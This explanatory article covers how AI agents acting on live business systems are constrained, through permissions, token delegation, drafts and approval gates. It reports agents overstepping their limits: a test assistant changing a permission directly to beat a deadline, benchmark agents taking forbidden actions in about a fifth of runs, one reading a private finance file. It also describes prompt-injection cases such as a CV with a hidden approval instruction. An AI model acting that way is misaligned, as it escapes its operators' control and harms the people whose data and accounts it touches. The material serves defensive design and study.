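# AI agents that change production systems: user permissions, drafts and approval gates

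## What does an AI agent do on a production system, and what can limit it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. A production system is a live system, rather than a test copy, that a business or its customers depend on, such as the directory of staff accounts, the customer database, the ticket queue or the automated workflows that connect them. Companies now let agents change these systems, for example by resetting passwords, closing tickets, correcting records or rewriting code. The controls that limit this work are mostly older than language models and come from long-running efforts to decide which people and programs may do what on a shared computer.

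An invented example is used throughout. An IT administrator can edit 60 workflows, which are saved series of steps that a platform runs automatically when an event triggers them. The workflows are in three workspaces, each a shared area that holds one team's workflows. She can also disable any of her company's 4,000 staff accounts. One of the workflows handles offboarding. When an employee leaves, it disables their account and cancels the software licences the company pays for in their name. Lately it has left one licence active, and the administrator asks an agent to fix the workflow.

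### From a request to a change

A language model by itself only produces output such as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains how that output leads to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a specification of the inputs it takes. When the model selects a tool, it outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. Ordinary code reads the request, performs the operation and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another request.

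In the offboarding case, the model might first request the workflow's definition, then the log of its recent runs. The log shows that the licence step looks up leavers by an email address that an earlier step has already deleted. The model requests an edit that swaps the two steps, and the code saves it. If the developer has also supplied a tool for disabling accounts, the code would carry out a request to disable one in the same way.

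The model never runs anything on its own. Other code executes each request, and that code can block it. A policy check fits naturally at this step, meaning code outside the model that allows or blocks each action by fixed rules. Who controls this step depends on the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually receives those results only after the tool has run. The customer's application executes shell commands, file edits and calls into a company's internal systems, so it can check them first.

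### Acting now, and writing something that acts later

An agent that disables an account acts directly. By the time the call returns, the user can no longer log in. Any check has to come before the call, because afterwards the only option is repair. A disabled account is easy to re-enable, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

When an agent edits the offboarding workflow, the change has no effect until the next employee leaves. Until then, people can read it, test it or discard it. After that, the change affects every employee who leaves, and the workflow runs under its own login, which may not be the agent's. An agent with no tool for disabling accounts can therefore still lock people out, for example by writing a wrong condition in the step that selects leavers.

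The two kinds of change overlap in practice. In Jira, a widely used system for tracking work, an automation rule can start an agent when a label or field changes, according to *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira*, a guide from Jira's vendor, Atlassian. Editing one field on a ticket is then a small direct action that may trigger a larger one. Making a rewritten workflow live is also a direct action, even if every earlier step was only writing.

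### Who may do what

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the rights and is therefore accountable for their use. When the administrator logs in, the platform authenticates her. When it lets her edit the offboarding workflow, it relies on an earlier authorization. There are different kinds of permission, so someone may be able to read a workflow but not change it.

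Most companies use role-based access, in which they attach rights to roles and then give people those roles. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline in which a reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while boarding staff can also print the full passenger list for their flights. The airline may withhold the list from the clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management, which has little to do with distrust. Jira has similar project roles, and Atlassian applies them to agents as well as people.

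A role, though, has to cover a whole job, which is much broader than a single task. The administrator's user rights (everything the systems technically let her do) must cover any work she may need to do in a year. The task scope, the part of those rights that her request covers, is one workflow and its logs. It excludes the other 59 workflows and direct action on any of the 4,000 accounts.

Saltzer and Schroeder address this gap with the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error, leaves fewer ways for privileged programs to interact, and reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. These reasons apply even without an attacker or a badly behaved program, so the principle carries over easily to agents.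 An agent's effective rights are what it can do in one run after all limits on the user and on the agent apply. Least privilege means bringing those rights as close to the task scope as the work allows.

Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted. If a developer forgets an entry in a list of permitted tools, the agent gets stuck and someone notices, whereas a missing entry in a list of forbidden tools leaves the agent with an ability that nobody meant it to have, probably unnoticed. Their principle of "complete mediation" requires checking every access to every object. A policy check on the workflow tool does little good if the agent also has a browser that is logged in to the same platform. Atlassian acknowledges that Jira's permissions govern access only to the work held in Jira, and that the agent's own settings govern what it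 can do with its other tools.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ordinary permission systems do not by themselves narrow a user's rights to those a task needs, because they have no record of the task. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the system allows or refuses the request depending on who is running the program.

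Suppose the agent runs under an administrator's login and sends a call to disable an account. The platform checks whether the administrator has permission to disable that account. She does, so the platform disables it. Nothing in the call shows that her request to the agent was about a licence.

Miller and colleagues note that access lists in practice name user accounts, because administrators can keep track of those. In 2003, they knew of no access-list system that treated each running process as a separate holder of rights. Such lists therefore leave out short-lived processes, such as an agent run that lasts only minutes.

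Ambient authority does most harm when a program works for more than one party. The standard example is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it the right to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

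The compiler had the right to write to the billing file and used it on behalf of a customer who did not. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its rights for someone who lacks them. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer's and its own, that it could not keep apart. He considers having the compiler refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer without a token for the billing file then could not direct the compiler to write to it.

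His remark about timing may be the most useful here. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler another permission. A company makes the same kind of change when it connects a well-tested agent to one more system.

An agent can become a confused deputy in two ways. It may use the rights of its own service account (an account that belongs to software) to do something for a colleague who has no right to do it. Or it may hold the administrator's rights and act on text that someone else wrote. An agent that misunderstands the administrator and edits the wrong workflow is not a confused deputy, because nobody has gained the use of rights they lack. That kind of mistake needs different remedies.

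### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model complies. His main purpose is to warn security staff against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. The comparison is reassuring because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

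Language models have no equivalent place to put the barrier. The developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Researchers try to detect injected instructions, to mark outside material as data, or to train models to give the developer's instructions priority. David C regards all of these as ways to make a successful attack less likely. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that there will never be a complete fix. He advises designers to assume that an attacker might get direct use of every tool the agent has, and to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. This advice holds even if his unproven judgement about the technology is too pessimistic. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model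 processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, the offboarding agent would lose the power to disable accounts when it read a ticket from an outside supplier.

It is less clear how common the attack is in practice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that this was the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. The ranking is best read as practitioners' judgement of the danger. OWASP ranked "excessive agency" third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). The term roughly means that software has more tools, rights or freedom to act than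 its job needs, which largely determines how much an injected instruction can do.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is no access control

The easiest way to limit the offboarding agent would be to instruct it to change only this workflow and never disable an account. The instruction is worth including, and a capable model will usually follow it, but it doesn't restrict the agent's access. The model predicts its output from the instruction together with the ticket, the logs and whatever else the agent has read. It might still output a request to disable an account, perhaps because an injected instruction called for it or because a test of the repair seemed to need a disabled account. The platform would then receive a well-formed request under a valid login and carry it out.

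In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many computers had features that prevented mistakes but could not stop a determined user, and they refused to count these as protection. An instruction in a prompt is the same kind of feature. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) likewise advises against using the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's request, as a security control. Atlassian argues that a guardrail works only if the surrounding system enforces it. Atlassian sells such a system, but the argument applies no matter who makes the system.

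A policy check on the workflow's identifier blocks edits to any of the other 59 workflows, regardless of what the model has read. But it compares only identifiers, so it allows a faulty edit to the right workflow, such as a repair that cancels the wrong people's licences. Catching that error requires control over both the content of the change and when it goes live.

### The controls in order

On a platform that has all five of the usual controls, the agent's repair meets them in this order:

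1. **User rights:** the platform refuses anything the administrator could not do herself, which still leaves 60 workflows and 4,000 accounts within reach.
2. **Workspace:** if the company confines the agent to the team workspace that holds the offboarding workflow, the workflows in the other two drop out of reach.
3. **Draft:** the platform saves the agent's edit as a draft, a change that has not yet replaced the live version, so the old workflow keeps running for the next leaver.
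4. **Publishing right:** only someone with the right to make a draft live, which the company can hold separately from the right to edit, can put the repair into service.
5. **Approval gate:** the change cannot proceed until an authorised person or process accepts it.

The last two apply what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because when different people hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open it. If the administrator can edit, publish and approve, and the agent runs with all her rights, the agent can approve its own changes, so a single accident or deception is enough again.

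A request to disable an account goes through fewer checks. It has no draft state and needs no publishing right, and staff accounts do not sit in a team's workspace. The only limits on what the agent can do to the 4,000 accounts are the administrator's own rights and an approval gate, if the company has added one.

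## How does an agent act with a user's rights?

The administrator's rights limit an agent only if the target system applies them to the agent's calls, which depends on how the agent logs in. The four common arrangements differ in whose rights the target system checks and whose name it records in its log.

| How the agent logs in | Whose rights the target system checks | Who appears in its log |
| --- | --- | --- |
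| With the user's own login (impersonation) | The user's | The user |
| Under its own identity, for a named user (delegation) | The user's and the agent's | Both |
| With a service account | The service account's | The service account |
| With a login stored by whoever built the agent (a shared connection) | The builder's | The builder |

### Borrowed and stored logins

Impersonation means the agent acts as the user, so the target system cannot distinguish the two. It takes almost no setup, because the administrator only has to paste her password into the agent's settings or let the agent work in a browser where she is already logged in. An agent that runs on her laptop under her account has much the same effect. NIST, the US standards institute, warned about this laptop setup in an August 2026 blog post. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary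 of the post, such agents are also hard to track in a central register of identities.

An agent can impersonate a user without receiving all of the user's rights. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one access credential for another, describes an impersonator as having the user's rights within a defined context. An administrator can restrict that context to certain operations, a short period or a single use. However limited the context, impersonation removes the distinction between the agent and the user.

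That loss matters most after something goes wrong. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, points out that a log may show an employee's account reaching a system without showing whether the employee did it, an agent did it for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. If 30 staff accounts are disabled one afternoon, the log lists the administrator for each one, even if an agent did it. The company also can't enforce a rule that only people may disable accounts, because the staff directory can't distinguish the administrator from an agent using her account.

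With a service account, the log at least records that software acted, but not for whom, and the target system checks the account's rights no matter who made the request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler and billing file. The agent's operator could write code that checks each user's rights first, but that code would have to copy the target system's permission rules and keep up with every change to them.

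An agent can exceed a user's rights even when nobody is malicious. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a test in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team's assistant was supposed to file requests for access, but when a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, it skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permission directly. An assistant with a shared admin account would have succeeded, and the log would have shown what looked like a legitimate grant by a service account.

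A shared connection is a stored login that one person sets up and others use when they run an agent or workflow. The target system checks the rights of the person who set it up, even when a colleague with fewer rights runs the agent. The resulting log can be more misleading than a service account's, because it names a real person who may not have been involved.

### Delegation, step by step

In delegation, the agent acts for the user under its own identity, and the system records both identities. The usual mechanism is the token exchange that RFC 8693 defines. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. An authorization server issues tokens, small pieces of data that state what the holder may do, and the application presents one with each call. Jones and colleagues' typical case is a web service that has to call a second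 service for a user. An agent can take the place of the first service:

1. The administrator logs in, and the authorization server issues a token that identifies her. This is the subject token.
2. The agent's code holds another token that identifies the agent, called the actor token.
3. The code sends both tokens to the authorization server, names the workflow platform as the target, and asks for the right to read and edit workflows.
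4. The server validates the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user. The administrator's token can contain a field called `may_act` that names who is allowed to do so.
5. The server issues a new token for the workflow platform, and the agent's code presents it with each call.

In the offboarding example, the contents of the new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
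  "aud": "https://workflows.company.example",
  "exp": 1793088060,
  "scope": "workflows:read workflows:edit",
  "sub": "it-admin@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "workflow-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the system that should accept it, and the time it expires (in seconds since the start of 1970). `scope` lists the permitted operations. `sub` is the subject, the administrator for whom the call is made, and `act` is the actor that makes it. The platform can look up the rights of both the administrator and the actor and record both names in its log.

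If the agent's code leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which would look the same but without the last line. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation, because the server's policy decides whether the new token names both parties.

RFC 8693 standardises the exchange but leaves most decisions about trust to whoever deploys it. For instance, the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the company cancels the administrator's original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. The sample token in Jones and colleagues expires after one minute, which keeps that period short. The server should also require the agent's code to prove its identity before any exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

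### Naming one action on one resource

The scope in the token above covers editing workflows in general. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, explain that scopes work for coarse requests, such as reading someone's profile, and are not enough for a request such as transferring 45 euros to one particular merchant. Their extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds a structured field that can name a type of resource, a specific item and the permitted actions. For the offboarding repair, it could contain:

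```json
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "workflow", "identifier": "offboarding",
    "datatypes": ["definition"], "actions": ["read", "edit"] },
  { "type": "workflow", "identifier": "offboarding",
    "datatypes": ["run_log"], "actions": ["read"] }
]
```

The two entries are separate because an entry grants every combination of what it lists. A single entry with both kinds of data and both actions would also let the agent edit the run log, and so tamper with the record of what the workflow did. The authorization server must refuse any entry whose type or fields it doesn't recognise, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default.

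Neither standard determines what the administrator is allowed to delegate. As Vuppala notes in Biometric Update, the organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce that decision.

### The intersection rule

The usual answer to what an agent should be able to do for a user is that its effective rights are the intersection of the user's rights and the agent's own ceiling. The ceiling is the most that the company lets this agent do for anybody. If U is the set of the user's rights and A is the agent's ceiling, the effective rights are

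E = U ∩ A.

Suppose the company has 200 workflows. It lets the agent edit any of them but gives it no rights over staff accounts. The administrator can edit 60 workflows and disable 4,000 accounts. When the agent works for her, it has only the rights they both hold, so it can edit her 60 workflows but can't disable any accounts. When a colleague who can edit five workflows asks the same agent for help, it can edit only those five.

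An agent that instead used its ceiling as a service account could edit 140 workflows that the administrator cannot, and an agent with her full login could disable all 4,000 accounts. The intersection stops users from borrowing the agent's rights, which was the flaw in Hardy's compiler, and stops the agent from using any of her rights that the company never meant agents to have. It still leaves the other 59 workflows open to an injected instruction.

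Official guidance supports the two halves of the rule separately. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, part of Amazon's advice to customers who build agents on its cloud, says that when a person has initiated the request, the agent's actions "must be bounded by that user's permissions". The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors cover the ceiling. They want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys and only the permissions that its approved tasks require. The clearest statement of the combined check is in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a research proposal from Huawei rather than official guidance. It proposes that a system validate every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment.

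Computing the intersection is hard because a program has to know what each permission means. Suppose the administrator's permission is called "admin" and the agent's ceiling is called "edit". A program that compares the words finds no overlap, although the right answer is "edit". Similarly, "write" includes "read" on some systems but not on others. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, and warn against relying on a simple text comparison. Each platform therefore needs its own rules, and a mistake in them can widen or narrow what agents may do without anyone noticing.

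The authorization server can compute the intersection of the user's and the agent's rights once and write the result into the token, or the target system can compute it at every call. Computing it once is faster, but the result stays fixed until the token expires. The six agencies describe the extreme case, in which a system checks permissions only when the agent starts up and an attacker later exploits an old "allow" decision. Checking at each call avoids this, provided the target system can look up the current rights of both the user and the agent.

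### Systems that know only users and service accounts

Many older systems cannot do that because they have a table of user accounts and perhaps some service accounts, but no field for an agent acting on a person's behalf. If such a system accepts a delegation token but ignores the `act` field, the agent is in effect impersonating the user, even if the authorization server recorded the delegation correctly.

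One remedy is to put a service between the agent and the old system, as Vuppala's design does for access requests. The agent can only check who has access and submit requests for changes. A separate provisioning service holds the login that can change permissions, and the agent never sees that login. Once an approver has accepted a request, the provisioning service reads the approved details from the request record, ignores anything the agent sends it, and makes the change. The old system's log then shows only the provisioning service, so an investigator has to find the matching request record to learn who asked for the change. This works only if the company keeps both the log and the request record and links them by a request number. The provisioning service is itself a powerful program working for many people, and a careless version of it would be a new confused deputy.

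### Runs with no user present

The rule also doesn't work for runs without a user. AWS treats these as a separate pattern, in which a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent starts the run. For example, if the offboarding agent inspects the workflow's log at two every night, no user has logged in, so there is no fresh subject token to exchange.

One option is to keep the administrator's delegation in force. RFC 8693 allows the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent's code can trade for new access tokens, when the user is no longer present. The nightly run then still has her as its subject. But the company has to decide what happens when she changes jobs, because a system that keeps using rights recorded months ago has the old "allow" problem again. For delayed changes, Vuppala recommends checking again, just before the change, that the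 requester is still eligible.

An agent can instead run under a service account. Its permissions are then not limited by any user's rights, only by its own permission ceiling, which should be much lower than for a run that a person starts. An agent that inspects logs at night probably needs no edit rights.

Ibrahim and Li would rule out this second option because they require agents to function only with a delegation from a user. AWS allows the option. Under the stricter rule, somebody is always answerable for a run, but the rule fits event-driven work poorly. When a changed label on a ticket starts an agent, the responsible user might be whoever changed the label or whoever wrote the rule that starts the agent, and their rights may differ greatly. A company can get most of the accountability by naming an owner for each service account, without claiming that the owner was present for the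 run.

Delegation also does not cover work that the agent saves to run later. The repaired offboarding workflow runs under its own login, and no one checks at that point whether the administrator would have been allowed to take the same actions.

### Chains of sub-agents

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. Suppose that `workflow-agent` wants to test its repair on a dummy employee and asks `directory-agent`, which manages staff accounts, to create one. RFC 8693 represents such a chain by placing one actor inside another:

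```json
"sub": "it-admin@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "directory-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "workflow-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the call, and the inner ones are its predecessors, so the log has a full history. For access decisions, however, the standard requires the target system to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. The staff directory therefore checks the administrator and `directory-agent`. Both may disable accounts, so the check passes even though the company gave `workflow-agent` no rights over accounts. Unless something else limits the token's permissions, `workflow-agent` can again get the 4,000 accounts disabled through a single handover to `directory-agent`.

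The fix is to narrow the rights at every exchange, so that no token permits anything the previous one did not. The narrowed rights go in `scope`, which the target system does take into account because it is a top-level field. If a user with rights U acts through a chain of two agents with ceilings A₁ and A₂, the effective rights are U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token can be narrower than the old one but leave this to the authorization server. Ibrahim and Li want the narrowing to be mandatory and call it attenuation.

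Under strict narrowing, `directory-agent` can't create the dummy employee either, because A₁ contains no rights over accounts and the intersection for the staff directory is therefore empty. To make the handover work, the company would have to formally give `workflow-agent` some rights over accounts, which would raise its ceiling in every other run too. It is often safer to let the chain fail and have a person start `directory-agent` separately.

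Ibrahim and Li also object on practical grounds that long chains of nested tokens add overhead, and that a token's contents are fixed when it is issued, while an agent may come up with an action that nobody listed in advance. They propose keeping the delegations in a central graph of users, agents and resources, which the system consults at each request. This makes delegations faster to change, but every target system then depends on the graph.

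Operators may not know that a chain exists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can spawn sub-agents in ways operators do not always see. They advise companies to prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an explicit expiry and a recorded chain of grants. CoSAI, an AI security industry group, recommends authorisation at every hop, according to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*.

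### Answers that reach other readers

The checks described so far limit what an agent may read or change, but not who sees the result. Suppose the administrator asks the agent to explain its repair in the ticket. She has permission to read the workflow's log and to write in the ticket, so the agent can do both. Its explanation lists the employees the fault affected, including one whose departure the company has not announced. Every check passed, but forty people can read the ticket, including some who have no right to read the log.

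A similar problem arises in a group chat, where an agent that answers with the rights of the person who asked may reveal things the others aren't allowed to see. The strict solution is to use only the rights that every reader shares, but in a large group this may leave the agent with almost no information to use. A company can also have the agent send answers that contain restricted information privately to the person who asked, though this makes the agent less useful to the group.

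Combining data can make it more sensitive. An agent with a file of customer names and the rights of Saltzer and Schroeder's reservation clerk could rebuild in minutes much of the passenger list that the airline withholds from the clerk. The airline's rule relied partly on the clerk being too slow to do this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lists users' access to agent-aggregated data as an open question.

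### What platforms offer now

Workato's platform for building workplace agents supports two of the arrangements, according to its documentation, *Agent Studio security*. Each of an agent's abilities, which Workato calls skills, can run either on the connection that the builder configured or on "verified user access", where each employee logs in with their own credentials when the skill runs. With verified user access, an employee whose role in Salesforce (a customer database) does not allow changes to sales records cannot make them through the agent, even if the agent has a skill for it. Salesforce enforces this itself, so nobody has to copy its rules.

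In the setup Workato describes, the skill acts with the employee's identity, which amounts to impersonation in the target system. The agent can do only what the employee's rights and the skills chosen for the employee's group both allow. Whether an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the employee's depends on Workato's own audit trail. The employee's rights limit the agent only if the builder set the skill to use the employee's connection. If it uses the builder's connection, everyone who can use the skill can act with the builder's rights.

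Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, uses token exchange. Its *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) explains that the company's Token Vault stores users' tokens for services such as Google, Slack and GitHub, and gives an agent a short-lived token when it needs one. The model should never hold a credential, so that an injected instruction cannot make it reveal one. Auth0 admits that many systems in use instead put keys directly into the code of their tools. It also recommends limits that ordinary scopes cannot express. In its example, the authorization system stores a refund limit of $50 for a support agent and refuses when the agent attempts a refund of $75, regardless of what the customer or the model has written.

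### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The two OAuth extensions are finished enough to use, and the IETF, which develops internet standards, has published both as Proposed Standards. The remaining difficulty is getting systems from different vendors to interpret them in the same way. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft of 30 April 2026, reports that existing specifications do not represent the actor consistently across the common kinds of token, so companies resort to private conventions. He proposes that every token separately identify the registered application, the person who authorises the action, and the actor that carries it out. One registered application might run a dozen agents, so its name alone doesn't show which of them acted.

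Rich Authorization Requests currently give an application no standard way to discover which types of request a system understands, so developers have to agree on them beforehand. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) addresses this gap. The IETF hosts both documents as individual proposals, which does not mean it endorses them. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 unless he renews it.

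NIST is working on how companies should apply such standards to agents. NIST (2026) released its concept paper in February, asked what new problems agents bring compared with other software, and took comments until 2 April. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, in Biometric Update, covers a conference where Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said it had received about 650 responses by email. Respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards, and the larger camp preferred to develop the existing ones. Galluzzo wants to settle the basics first, including how to tell agents from people and how to establish a delegation.

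In its August post, NIST cautioned that moving to modern protocols does not automatically end overly broad access. A delegation token that names both the user and the agent can still carry far too many rights. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written at NIST with a co-author from the research organisation MITRE, set out ten principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a detailed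 practice guide.

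## Do agents keep to their task when their rights allow more?

If an agent has the administrator's full rights, only the model's own behaviour keeps it to the one workflow she asked about.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, describes this gap with two sets. P contains every action the system permits. D, which lies inside P, contains the actions that the agent's instructions assign to it. A violation is an action that changes something and belongs to

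P \ D,

which means that it is in P but not in D. P corresponds to the agent's effective rights, and D to the task scope.

Suppose the agent notices that the onboarding workflow, which sets up accounts for new employees, also has two steps in the wrong order, and fixes it. It then disables a real employee's account to see whether the repaired offboarding workflow cancels the licences. Both actions are in P and outside D. A ceiling without rights over accounts would remove the second action from P, but the edit to the onboarding workflow would still be in P and outside D. The administrator might welcome the edit, but she didn't ask for it, and someone else may rely on the current order of the steps.

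The boundary of D is often unclear. A request to fix the workflow doesn't settle whether the agent may also cancel the licence that the fault left active. Kanchi avoids this difficulty by giving each agent a written record of the resources assigned to it. The definition also leaves out reading, although an agent that opens a confidential file for no reason has gone beyond its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes reading from places known to be sensitive, such as a folder of login keys.

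### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents go beyond the scope of their task when nothing stops them. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, released in October 2026, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded a person's instructions. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions fall outside the authorization. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post from the user's account. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

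The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with simulated services. No access control blocks the forbidden actions, so an agent that tries to post on the forum will succeed. Every task can also be completed within the authorization. The researchers checked this by having another model carry out both the authorized and the forbidden route in a fresh copy of the environment. The run continues after the task is complete, so the researchers can also detect an agent that answers the question and then cleans up something nobody mentioned. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses anything outside the task, but never gives a warning unprompted.

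Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. In most, the pressure comes from something ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the assigned one, or a correct procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. The remaining tasks use prompt injection. Vuppala's test assistant was also under ordinary pressure when it skipped the access request because a deadline was close.

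Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it acts). They ran each model at both effort levels in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and calls it repeatedly as it works. The agent took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework.

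Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so users can infer little from a completed task about whether the agent overstepped. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under prompt injection (17.6%). Even a company that screened out every injected instruction would still have to deal with the ordinary pressures.

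The figure doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. They built every task around a pressure that had already led some agent to overstep, and routine work probably involves fewer such pressures. But the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions on its list, and no run is longer than 35 turns, so it misses other violations and any that emerge over days. A language model judged the runs, though a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97 of 100 cases.

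An agent's good behaviour in one run is also weak evidence that it will behave well in the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 30 tasks three times in every configuration. Agents completed the task within its scope in 75.7% of runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of the combinations of task and configuration.

### More reasoning, and asking the user

Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect of effort differed by model. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The other two models' rates barely changed.

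One likely reason is that reasoning cannot supply missing information, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause. If the administrator never said whether the agent may cancel the old licence, thinking longer will not reveal what she wants. An agent may also do more when set to higher effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort often kept exploring until it ran out of steps. In one run, the user asked it to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there.

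An agent can get the missing information by asking. In 31.8% of runs, agents consulted the simulated user before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Every model and framework overstepped less often in runs where the agent consulted the user, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task.

This doesn't show that asking caused the lower rate, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly when the boundary was conspicuous, and may have been less likely to cross it in those runs anyway. A trial that randomly decided which runs could contact the user would test whether asking itself lowers the rate. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both contacted the user and overstepped, it asked only after its first forbidden action, so the 14.0% combines runs with timely questions and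 runs with late ones. The simulated user also always gives immediate, definite answers, whereas a real administrator may be unavailable or agree without reading.

The user can also state the scope at the start. Qu and colleagues tested this with coding agents on 76 harmless requests, each with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller in their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied several other features. The difference there was 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

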